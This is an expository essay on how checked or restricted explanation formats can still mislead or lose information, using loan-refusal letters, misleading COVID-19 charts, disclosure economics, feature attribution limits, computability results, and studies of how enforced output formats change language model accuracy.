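### What readers infer from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people communicate more than their words mean. He argued that speakers normally cooperate by telling the truth, giving as much information as the listener needs, keeping to the point and expressing themselves clearly. Listeners rely on this. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the teacher knows how good the student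 is at philosophy and would have mentioned any talent for it, and so concludes that the student has none.

Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature. It isn't part of what the sentence means, so it can be false when the sentence is true. The writer can also cancel it without contradiction, for example by adding "and his philosophy is even better".

Implicature explains how the doctor's true answer could mislead the dying woman about her son. Saul argues that misleading someone in this way is usually morally no better than lying. But the difference matters a great deal for an explanation language, because an implicature depends on what the reader expects the writer to know and mention, and a checker has no access to those expectations.

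### Two reasons for one refusal

Applicant B has a listed postcode (p), high debt (d) and a low income (i), and the lender's rule refuses anyone with p, or with both d and i. The table tests every possible reason for B's refusal:

| Features held fixed | Is refusal guaranteed? | Is the reason minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | |
| d | No | |
| i | No | |
| p | Yes | Yes |
| d, i | Yes | Yes |
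| p, d | Yes | No, because p is enough |
| p, i | Yes | No, because p is enough |
| p, d, i | Yes | No, because p is enough |

B therefore has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, {p} and {d, i}. A lender that would rather not mention postcodes can write "Refused because of high debt and low income" and attach a valid certificate.

B is likely to reason as Grice described:

1. The lender knows why it refused me.
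2. If my postcode had been enough for a refusal, I would need to know that.
3. The letter doesn't mention my postcode.
4. So my postcode didn't matter.

B pays off the debt, applies again, and is refused because of the postcode. The letter was true and even minimal, but it led B to a false belief.

The certificate does limit how often the lender can do this. Suppose each feature applies to half of the applicants, independently of the others. There are then eight equally common kinds of applicant, and four of them have a listed postcode. For three of those four, {p} is the only minimal sufficient reason, so the lender has to mention the postcode. Only people like B can receive a letter that leaves it out. A journalist who collected enough letters would discover the postcode rule, but B can't discover it from a single letter.

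The lender could add "Other reasons may also have been sufficient" to every letter. This would stop careful readers from drawing the false conclusion, but it wouldn't tell B anything about postcodes, since people with only one reason would get the same line.

A better format for B would require the lender to certify a set of changes that would lead to acceptance. Such a set has to remove both reasons for B's refusal, so it must include the postcode and either debt or income. If a feature is enough for a refusal by itself, every valid set of changes must include it. The format gives less protection when features count only in combination. Suppose a system refuses anyone who has at least 10 of 20 features, and an applicant has all 20. The applicant would have to lose 11 of them to be accepted, and the lender could pick 11 that don't include the postcode.

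### Requiring every reason

Another remedy is to give omissions a fixed meaning. If a railway timetable doesn't show a train at 3 p.m., passengers conclude that there isn't one. This is a closed-world reading, the convention that whatever a text or diagram doesn't show is asserted to be absent. The printer table follows the same convention, so an empty cell means the printer lacks the function.

Under a closed-world reading, a letter that gives B only {d, i} also means that there is no other minimal sufficient reason, so omitting {p} makes the letter false, not just misleading. A checker can show this by finding a sufficient set of features that doesn't contain any of the listed reasons. Here it finds {p} and rejects the letter. The lender has to write something like "Either of these was enough for a refusal: a listed postcode, or high debt together with low income."

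The convention helps only readers who know about it. It also covers only the features in the language's vocabulary, so it can't reveal that the system used a feature outside that vocabulary. And a verifier that finds one reason and then runs out of time can't report that reason alone, because doing so would assert that there are no others.

The main cost is length. In the system that refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 features, every set of ten features is a minimal sufficient reason for the applicant who has them all. The number of such sets is

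20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

At 50 reasons to a page, the complete letter would be almost 3,700 pages long. One sentence would be just as complete and more useful to the applicant: "You had all 20 of these features, and any 10 were enough." So the problem is partly that the language can only list reasons one by one.

A richer language can't always help, though. For any collection of these ten-feature sets, there is a rule that refuses an applicant if and only if they have every feature in at least one of the sets. For the applicant with all 20 features, that collection is the complete list of minimal sufficient reasons. There are 2¹⁸⁴⁷⁵⁶ possible collections, and an unambiguous notation needs a different text for each, so some of the texts in any such notation must be at least 184,756 bits long, or about 23,000 ordinary characters. People tend to write much simpler rules, but a neural network's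 behavior may not have a short description.

### Explanations that mention everything

A writer can also avoid omissions by repeating the entire application. The letter would then contain every feature, whether or not it led to the refusal, and B would learn nothing from it.

Some tests of faithfulness reward this. One of them, the Counterfactual Test, inserts a word into a question and looks at the cases in which the model's answer changes. The score is the share of those cases in which the model's explanation mentions the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, point out that a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question each time. Their alternative is a correlation:

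score = corr(M, I)

M is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. I is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't. A model scores well only if its explanations mention inserted words that changed the answer more often than those that didn't.

Suppose researchers insert 100 words, of which 20 change the answer:

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Irrelevant words mentioned | Counterfactual Test | Correlation |
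|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | None |
| Select | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 75% | 0.62 |

The selective explanations leave out five words that mattered, but a reader can learn much more from them.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 language models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally had higher correlations. Training models to follow instructions, or asking them for more comprehensive explanations, had a less clear benefit. Much of the difference came from length, because wordier explanations mentioned more of both the words that mattered and the words that didn't. The test is crude, since the inserted words were random adjectives and adverbs, and a model can mention a word without presenting it as a reason. Still, it suggests that asking a model to leave nothing out mostly replaces omissions with mentions of words that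 didn't matter.

### Accurate charts of selected data

Data charts provide the best evidence on how often people mislead with accurate material. Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, studied 9,958 Twitter posts that contained charts about COVID-19. Most of these posts only reported facts, but 1,539 used a chart to argue for an opinion. The researchers found a reasoning error in 1,291 of the opinion posts, or 84%, and classified those posts as misleading. A post could have several problems:

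| Problem | Share of the 1,291 misleading posts |
|---|---|
| Faulty inference about causes | 54% |
| Cherry-picked data or dates | 45% |
| Arbitrary threshold, such as "only" 15% more deaths | 35% |
| Chart that broke a common design rule | 11% |
| Author misread the chart | 1% |

The design rules cover familiar tricks such as cutting off the bottom of an axis. Charts in posts without reasoning errors broke these rules slightly more often than charts in the misleading posts, at 13%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A charting language that enforced all these rules would have blocked at most about a ninth of the misleading posts, and people could often have made the same faulty argument with a chart that followed the rules.

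In one example of cherry-picking, the author compared American COVID-19 cases in July and August 2020 with cases in the same weeks of 2021, after vaccines became available. Cases were higher in 2021, so the author suggested that the vaccination campaign had failed. The selected weeks left out a large fall in cases that spring. Both curves were accurate, and the charts could pass Mackinlay's test, which requires a chart to express all the chosen facts and no others but doesn't cover facts the author left out.

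Another post called vaccinated people "super-spreaders", citing official data that most of the people with COVID-19 in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, were vaccinated. Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), a summary by the same researchers, explains that as many as 95% of the population may have been vaccinated. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 people are vaccinated, and that the disease infects 10% of them and 40% of the rest. There will be 95 cases among the vaccinated and 20 among the unvaccinated, even though vaccinated people are four times less likely to be infected. A schema that required the size of each group would have prevented this omission, just as a drug facts box prevents an advertiser from giving only the relative risk.

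The 84% is a share of the posts that argued for something, and the misleading posts made up only 13% of the whole sample. The researchers judged the reasoning in the posts and did not measure what readers came to believe. They first asked four people to rate how deceptive 400 of the posts were, but the raters rarely agreed. One researcher then classified all the posts, and a category such as "arbitrary threshold" leaves room for personal judgment.

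More recent work supports the main finding. *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 700 claims, posts and articles based on data and found that faulty reasoning about causes was the most common problem. The study deliberately sampled places where errors were likely, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in general. Adding context can also mislead, as leaving it out can. In what the paper calls scope dilution, an author includes so much data that the important part looks small. For example, a chart of temperatures over geological time can make recent warming almost invisible.

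### Adding context automatically

Many of these charts come from websites that let users choose which countries and dates to display. These sites could add other countries to every chart, so that nobody could export a flattering line on its own. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 487 people.

Each participant saw three charts of either countries' COVID-19 infections or companies' share prices. A caption described the country's approach as "one of the most effective", or the share as "one of the best investments", though each had done slightly worse than average. One chart showed only the praised country or share, while the other two also had five gray comparison lines. Participants estimated the country's or share's rank on a scale from 0 to 100.

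The comparison lines reduced the average error by a modest 5.3 points for countries and 3.25 points for shares on a 100-point scale. They had a larger effect on whether people felt they had enough context, raising the average rating by about 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. This feeling is evidently a poor guide to how much people have learned, because five lines chosen at random raised the rating as much as lines chosen to represent the data, even though the random lines were less helpful for estimating the rank of a share.

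The choice of comparison lines also matters. In one version, a language model picked similar countries or companies. For the COVID-19 charts, participants' estimates were worse with these lines than with no comparison at all, though participants often preferred them when they could choose. Similar countries may all have done unusually badly, which makes a mediocre result look good. Trust in the charts rose by about half a point when they had comparison lines, which isn't clearly an improvement when the caption is exaggerated.

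Adding context to charts automatically would solve only part of the problem. Screenshots of interactive dashboards made up 36% of the opinion posts in the study by Lisnic and colleagues, and a determined user can redraw a chart elsewhere. Comparison lines also wouldn't correct a caption that misstates the causes.

Software that looks for design tricks won't catch these captions either. Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *ChartCheck* that a checker has to understand the chart, the claim and the background, and then work out whether the claim follows. In *True (VIS) Lies*, Blasilli and Angelini (2026) gave this task to 16 AI models, including GPT-5.4, using 2,336 of the COVID-19 posts, half of which were misleading. The models had a basic ability to recognize misleading elements, but it depended on the wording of the request. Without a warning, they described much the same faults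 in sound posts as in misleading ones, so their criticisms alone would not help a reader tell the two apart.

### Why silence should give itself away

Economists have argued that none of this should be necessary, because if sellers can't lie, buyers can work out what a silent seller is hiding.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can label it with any true statement, however vague. If a label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

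The same reasoning works for quality. Suppose a product has a quality from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Sellers can prove their quality at no cost or stay silent. If everyone stays silent, buyers expect the average, which is 3. Sellers with a quality of 4 or 5 can then get a better price by disclosing it, and their departure lowers the average of those who remain:

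| Qualities still silent | Price of a silent seller's product | Who gains by disclosing? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

In the end only the worst sellers stay silent, and everyone knows it. Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman used it to question whether laws that force sellers to disclose information add anything to laws against lying.

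If the argument holds for the lender, an optional line could be enough. Suppose the form lets the lender certify that "the applicant's postcode was not a sufficient reason", and applicants think better of a lender that does so. The lender will then include the line whenever it can. It can't include it for B, so B should infer from the missing line that the postcode was enough for a refusal.

### Why silence often works anyway

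This argument needs strong assumptions. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman with many facts about a product, but notes that the proof treats even "I have reported everything I know" as a claim the buyer can verify. The proof therefore assumes that the buyer can check whether the report is complete, and the certificate in B's letter doesn't cover completeness.

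Milgrom also considers buyers who can take in only a few facts. There is then a stable outcome in which the salesman reports only the most favorable ones. Suppose one product has test scores of 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1, another has 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7, and the buyer has time for only two scores. The salesman will report 9 and 8 for either product. A sensible buyer knows that these are the best scores but still can't tell the products apart.

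In 1985 the accounting researcher Ronald Dye raised a different objection: some people are silent because they have nothing to disclose. Take 100 sellers, of whom 50 don't know the quality of their product and can't prove their ignorance. The other 50 know it, with ten at each level. If the informed sellers with qualities of 1 and 2 stay silent, they join the 50 who don't know, whose products have an average quality of 3. The average for all 70 silent sellers is

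(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.57

A seller with a quality of 3 does better by disclosing it, but one with a quality of 2 does better by staying silent. The unraveling stops there, and 20 sellers hide bad news by staying silent like the uninformed sellers. If only ten of the 100 sellers were uninformed, the price a silent seller gets would fall to about 1.71, and only those with the lowest quality would hide. An escape value such as "insufficient evidence" creates the same kind of cover. The more often writers honestly need it, the less suspicious it looks when someone uses it to conceal a reason.

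Unraveling also depends on how suspicious people are of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using a game in which one player had private information and could disclose it to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback about their mistakes. On average, senders predicted the receivers' behavior accurately, so withholding was a sound strategy. In the example with five qualities, if buyers took silence to mean 2 instead of 1, the worst sellers would gain by staying silent, and sellers with a quality of 2 would gain nothing by disclosing it.

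Loan applicants have little chance to learn this suspicion, because they receive few letters and rarely find out what a letter left out. Requiring the line about the postcode would therefore be safer than hoping that B notices its absence.

Requiring disclosure can still fail if the writer controls the presentation. *Complex Disclosure*, a second experiment by the same researchers, required senders to report their information truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report. Senders chose complicated reports more than half the time, and they benefited because receivers made systematic mistakes in interpreting them. Receivers may not have seen the complexity as a tactic, or may have been too confident that they could understand it.

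A lender that has to give every reason could likewise hide the postcode in a long, complete list. A short required field would make that harder: "Was the applicant's postcode enough for a refusal by itself? Yes or no." In B's case, a checker with access to the rule would accept only "yes". But the form's designer has to suspect in advance that postcodes matter.

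## What restricted languages can no longer say, and what that costs

A form with no field for postcodes prevents both false statements about them and the true one that B needed. Euler's circles exclude some consistent claims along with contradictions. Restrictions can make other truths much longer to state, and language models may give worse answers when they have to use a particular format.

### One number for each feature

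Many tools explain a model's prediction by giving each input feature a score. The best known, SHAP, starts from the model's average output, fills in the actual feature values one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every order.

Such a list can't show how two features work together. For example, two lamps can each have two switches but respond to them differently. One has two bulbs, each with its own switch. The other is a stairwell lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs, and it is lit when both switches are up or both are down.

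| Switches | Brightness of two-bulb lamp | Brightness of stairwell lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Both up | 100% | 100% |
| One up, one down | 50% | 0% |
| Both down | 0% | 100% |

If each switch is up half the time, both lamps have an average brightness of 50%. When both switches are up, each switch in the two-bulb lamp adds 25 points, whichever one SHAP fills in first. In the stairwell lamp, the first switch adds nothing, because the lamp is still as likely to be on as off, and the second adds 50 points. Averaged over both orders, each switch again gets 25 points. Someone who wanted darkness and had only these scores might put both switches down, which would leave the stairwell lamp fully lit.

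Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general result about scoring methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output. It is linear if, whenever one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

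A model with only one feature shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose two models predict the risk that a borrower won't repay, and applicants are equally likely to have each of three debts:

| Debt | Risk in model X | Risk in model Y |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 80% |
| $20,000 | 60% | 60% |
| $30,000 | 80% | 10% |

The average risk is 50% in both models. For an applicant who owes $20,000, a complete method must therefore give debt a score of +10 points in both. If the applicant pays off half the debt, the risk falls to 10% in model X but rises to 80% in model Y.

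Suppose a reader who sees "+10" advises paying off the debt with probability q. The advice is right with probability q for model X and 1 − q for model Y. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the reader ignored the score and tossed a coin.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any complete and linear method can fail in this way when the models are as flexible as neural networks. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that scores are useless for typical models. The researchers recommend deciding what the reader needs to know and testing that directly. Here, that would mean running the model again with a debt of $10,000.

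Rankings have a further problem when features are collinear, meaning they carry almost the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and checked the result by computer. For example, a lender's data might include both monthly and yearly income. One trained model may rely more on the monthly figure, while a retrained copy relies more on the yearly one. A faithful ranking then changes with each retraining, and a stable one misdescribes one of the models. Tying the two features avoids both problems but leaves the ranking incomplete.

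Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over many trained models. The averaged scores are more stable, but they describe a collection of models, and the applicant's refusal came from only one of them.

### The truths of arithmetic

A designer could add scores for pairs of features, then for groups of three, and so on. For some subjects, though, no additions would let the language state every truth without also letting it state falsehoods.

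The argument that every fixed grammar allows falsehoods doesn't apply to pure mathematics, where each sentence is either always true or always false. A grammar can exclude mathematical falsehoods such as "2 + 2 = 5" by permitting "a + b = c" only when the sum is right. But this language can't express "there is no largest prime number", so a designer might hope to extend it to express every truth about whole numbers.

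That is impossible if a program can identify which texts are well formed and translate each into ordinary arithmetic. The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

To see why, suppose a program H could. We could write another program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever, and if the answer is no, D stops. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H's answer was yes, so D should run forever. If D runs forever, H's answer was no, so D should stop. Either way there is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

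But if a language contained all the truths of arithmetic and no falsehoods, we could build H:

1. Turn "program P stops on this input" into a statement S about whole numbers. This is always possible, because we can code a complete run of a program as one very large number. S then means that such a number exists.
2. Go through all possible texts from shortest to longest, and translate each well-formed one into ordinary arithmetic.
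3. Wait until either S or "not S" appears.

Only the true one of the two will ever appear, and it must appear eventually, so H would always find the right answer. Turing's proof rules that out. This result is a version of the incompleteness theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

It matters whether a program can translate the language for readers. Suppose we numbered all the truths of arithmetic and let the numeral n mean the nth truth. Every numeral would be well formed and true, but no program could translate them all.

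The theorem limits the certificates described earlier. Suppose a language permits a mathematical claim only with a valid proof from true axioms. A program can check the proofs, and no falsehood gets through, so some truths must be missing. Some of these have the form "this program never stops". (The claim that a program does stop is easier, because a finished run proves it.)

Simpler subjects avoid this loss. A claim about the lender's rule concerns only eight kinds of applicant, so a program can check it for all of them, and a grammar could permit all the true claims and no others. The same is true even of arithmetic if it includes only addition, as Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929.

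### Programs that always stop

When an explanation is a program, a designer may want a language in which no program runs forever. Programmers call such a language total, and one way to build one is to allow only loops that count down to zero.

A total language always leaves out some function that a computer could calculate, as long as a program can recognize which texts are well formed. To prove this, list all the programs in the language that turn one whole number into another. The list might begin like this:

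| Program | Result for 1 | Result for 2 | Result for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P₁: always return 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| P₂: square the number | 1 | **4** | 9 |
| P₃: double the number | 2 | 4 | **6** |

Now define a new function by adding 1 to each result on the diagonal:

D(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

D gives 6, 5 and 7 for the first three numbers. It differs from every program Pₙ on input n, so it isn't on the list. But D is easy to compute. We find the nth program, run it on n and add 1. This always stops because every program on the list does.

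The computer scientist Robert Harper's blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) mentions a related limit. No total language can express its own interpreter, the program that runs other programs in the language. If it could, a writer could get D just by adding 1 to the interpreter's result.

### Explanations that become too long

Even when a total language can express a function, the program may be extremely long. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that there is no computable limit on how much longer it can be than the shortest program in a general-purpose language. For example, every total language can express some function whose shortest program in that language has more than 2ⁿ characters, where n is the length of the shortest general-purpose program.

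We can prove this by building such a function, which we'll call g:

1. List every program in the total language with at most 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ characters.
2. To find g(k), run the kth program on the list with input k and add 1. If the list has fewer than k programs, g(k) is 0.

By the same diagonal argument, g differs from every program on the list, so any program for it in the total language needs more than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ characters. Such a program exists because the total language can store g's results in a finite table. A program in a general-purpose language can instead carry out the two steps, which take far fewer than a million characters to write. Running them would take an extremely long time, but the theorem is only about program length.

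*Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* gives a simpler example, a program that adds 1 to any number below 10¹⁰⁰ and runs forever on larger ones. This takes a line or two in a general-purpose language, but a language that allowed only tables of inputs and outputs would need 10¹⁰⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The problem extends beyond programs that always stop. *On Measuring Non-Recursive Trade-Offs* (2009) defines it for any two systems of description as a difference in length that eventually exceeds any computable limit.

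Programs in total languages can be longer because they have to contain whatever guarantees that they will stop. In a general-purpose language, the programmer can prove this separately or not at all. According to *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026), there is no limit to how much leaving the guarantee out can shorten a program, because a program's length doesn't depend on how long it runs.

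Harper acknowledges that the theorem guarantees only that bad cases exist, and they might never arise in practice. But he gives an everyday example, finding the largest number that divides two others. We repeatedly subtract the smaller number from the larger until one of them is 0:

(18, 12) → (6, 12) → (6, 6) → (0, 6)

The process gives 6, and it must stop because the sum of the two numbers keeps falling, here from 30 to 18, 12 and 6. A language whose loops can only count down by one cannot use this fact directly. The programmer has to add a counter, which makes the program more complicated and slower.

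The example also shows why someone might accept that limitation. A total language would have rejected the program as written in the blog post, because it has no rule for two equal numbers and would get stuck at (6, 6).

Blum's theorem means that an explanation language may be able to express a truth, but only at a length no one could read. The theorem applies to an AI system that explains its decisions with programs in a total language, but not to a form with a few fixed fields. One remedy is to keep the guarantee separate from the program, as Necula did with proof-carrying code. People can then read a short program while a checker verifies a long proof.

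If a language requires proof that a program always stops, someone has to find that proof before the language can admit the program. The Collatz program halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, it goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before reaching 1. Nobody knows whether it stops for every starting number, so such a language can't yet admit it, even as an accurate description of what some piece of software does.

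### Do required formats make answers worse?

A language model may be less likely to find the right answer when it has to use a particular format, even if that format can express the answer briefly. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models on 500 competition math problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models answered either freely or in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The researchers sometimes only asked for the format and sometimes also enforced it with constrained decoding.

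The table shows average accuracy on the three tests, and how many percentage points it changed when the model had to use a format:

| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
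| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six models are open-weight, and all did worse with a format. Most of the loss came from asking for the format, which lowered their scores by 3.9 points on average in a comparison with identical prompts. Enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. A better decoding tool could therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

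The three newer closed models lost nothing on average when asked to use a format, but GPT-5.4 nano did badly when the researchers enforced any format except JSON. With enforced XML, its math accuracy fell by 59 points because the model often entered placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer. Its predecessor did not have this problem, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on JSON.

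These formats had a field for reasoning and a field for the answer, and both accepted almost any text. They barely restricted what the models could express, so the losses must have come from having to follow the format. Semantic regexes restrict content much more, yet researchers measured little loss of accuracy with them, so the degree of restriction is evidently a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost.

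One possible cause is that models work through problems more briefly when they have to use a format. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one. Right answers most often became wrong when the length changed a lot in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it fits the success of the remedies, which let the model reason before it has to use the format.

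One remedy was to let the model answer freely and then put its answer into the format in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. On a separate test of writing quality, asking for LaTeX lowered one model's score by 15.7 points, and adding the second step reduced the loss to 7.0 points.

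The open-weight models had at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently. Four closed models are too few to show that newer commercial models in general no longer have the problem.

### Permitting the right answer

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argued that enforcement itself does no harm if the prompt and the required format stay the same. Their proof concerns the final answer that a model gives after some fixed piece of reasoning. If P is the probability of the correct answer without enforcement, the probability with enforcement is

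P′ = P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P

T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each Z is the total probability the model gives to permitted tokens at the corresponding step of the correct answer. No Z is greater than 1, so dividing P by them can't make it smaller.

Suppose every answer is a single token and the correct answer is 187. The model gives 187 a probability of 0.45, other numbers 0.15 in total, and words 0.40. If the format permits only numbers, the total probability of the permitted answers, Z, is 0.60, and the probability of 187 rises to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

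The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer. If the answer is 2.5 and the schema accepts only whole numbers, the probability of a correct answer falls to 0, however high it was without the schema. The sentiment forms in *PhantomFill* had the same fault when they left out "insufficient evidence".

The proof also assumes that there is only one correct answer and counts answers in the wrong format as errors. Suppose a model gives "0.5" a probability of 0.6, "1/2" 0.1 and "1/3" 0.3, and the first two are equally correct. If the format permits only fractions, "1/2" rises to 0.25 and "1/3" to 0.75. By the proof's count, accuracy has improved from 10% to 25%, but for a reader who understands both notations, it has fallen from 70% to 25%.

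Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompts the same and found that accuracy was generally as good or better with enforcement. In one test, six Qwen models had to join the last letters of four names. The models reasoned freely before enforcement limited their answers to exactly four letters. Because this restriction excluded only wrong answers, it raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points compared with the same procedure without enforcement.

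These results mostly agree with *The Format Tax*, since both teams attribute most of the loss to prompts. The teams disagree about whether enforcement also causes a small loss, and the proof can't settle this when the format also restricts the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such restrictions can help or hurt. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it reduced one model's score on competition problems by 6.6%.

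Small models can do much worse when an output format is enforced. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn meeting requests into calendar entries in JSON. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% when the prompt only requested the format to 48.0% when Ray enforced it. All the entries were valid JSON in both cases. Almost all the errors with enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would accept.

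This result is puzzling. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *CRANE* that a sound decoding tool doesn't change an answer that is already well formed. All the answers in Ray's first condition passed the schema check, so enforcement should have made no difference. Perhaps the decoding tool applied stricter rules than the checker, for example about spacing or the order of fields. If so, it could have blocked correct answers that the checker would have accepted.

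*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), by several of the same researchers as the October work, describes a clearer case of a format excluding the right answer. Models had to solve word problems with formulas, but the grammar did not include round(), which some answers needed. Models sometimes used int() instead, which drops the decimals and so turns 2.7 into 2 rather than 3. The incorrect formula was well formed, so nothing in the output showed that a function was missing.

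A schema can also permit both the right answer and an incomplete one. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026), one task required a web search and an email, but the schema required only one action. The smallest model left out the email with or without schema enforcement. Another model included both actions, but its email contained only the numbers 1 to 5. Enforcement completely corrected some other mistakes, such as prices entered as text instead of numbers.

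### Answers without room to reason

Some formats leave the model no room to reason. If a format accepts only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer with its first token. It produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, so it can't take more steps for a harder question.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that this limits what the model can compute. If a grammar permits only a finite set of answers, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that consists of problems solvable by circuits whose depth doesn't grow with the size of the input. (The proof also assumes that the model calculates with limited precision.)

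Determining whether a chain of arrows leads from one box in a graph to another is probably outside TC⁰. A reviewer of a safety case might need to do this to find out whether a chain of support connects a particular piece of evidence to a claim. The problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which most researchers believe is larger than TC⁰. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly for every graph when it has to answer at once, though such a model could still do well on small graphs.

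Adding a reasoning section before the answer removes the limit. For any fixed procedure, there is a model of this kind that can, with enough room, carry it out by writing one step at a time and then give the answer in the required format. This result does not show that training will produce such a model. Banerjee and colleagues also leave open what happens when a restrictive grammar permits infinitely many answers.

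The tool CRANE lets a model reason freely and enforces a grammar only between special markers. On word problems that required a formula, one model with 7 billion parameters was right 38% of the time with CRANE, compared with 29% when it had to write only a formula and 29% when it could reason but nothing enforced the format. However, CRANE's grammar lacked the round() function. *Thinking Before Constraining* reported improvements of up to 32% over CRANE by restricting only the final answer.

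### Who designs the language?

George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) describes a government that plans to replace English with Newspeak, a language designed to make dissent impossible to express. Newspeak keeps the word "free" for sentences such as "This dog is free from lice", but it has no word for political freedom. People can still say "Big Brother is ungood", which criticizes the country's leader, but they don't have the words to argue for it.

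A lender that designs its own refusal form has a little of the power that Newspeak's designers had over its speakers. It can list debt and income as possible reasons, leave out postcodes, and truthfully tell a regulator that its system never enters an invalid reason. The form may look more trustworthy than an ordinary letter because a program has checked it. Applicants can still complain in ordinary English, which Newspeak's speakers could not, but they first have to suspect that something is missing.

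But a restricted language doesn't have to serve the powerful. Unlike Newspeak, which restricts the people the government rules, a refusal form restricts the lender. A regulator could design the form instead and include the question about whether the postcode alone was enough for a refusal. The objection is therefore strongest when the same organization makes the decision and designs the format, though a well-meaning regulator can also overlook a reason.

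A common reply is that the restricted format can be used alongside free prose. The two-step method in *The Format Tax* already produces both, since the model answers freely before it fills in the format. A lender could send applicants both the prose and the form. If the prose included a reason that the form had no field for, readers could object and the designer could add a field.

Adding a prose paragraph to the form gives up the guarantee for the letter as a whole. Applicant A's form might correctly give a listed postcode as the only reason, while the paragraph beneath it gives high debt. A program could check the form against the rule, but the paragraph could contain any claim that can be written in English. Many applicants would probably believe the paragraph because it is easier to read and sits next to a checked form. The lender could state that the form is correct wherever the two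 conflict, but this would help only applicants who noticed the conflict. If the model filled in the form from the prose, an unfaithful reason could also end up in the form.

The lender could instead keep the prose on file and send the applicant only the form. This would keep out any claim the form excludes, but the applicant would also never learn of a true reason if the form had no field for it.
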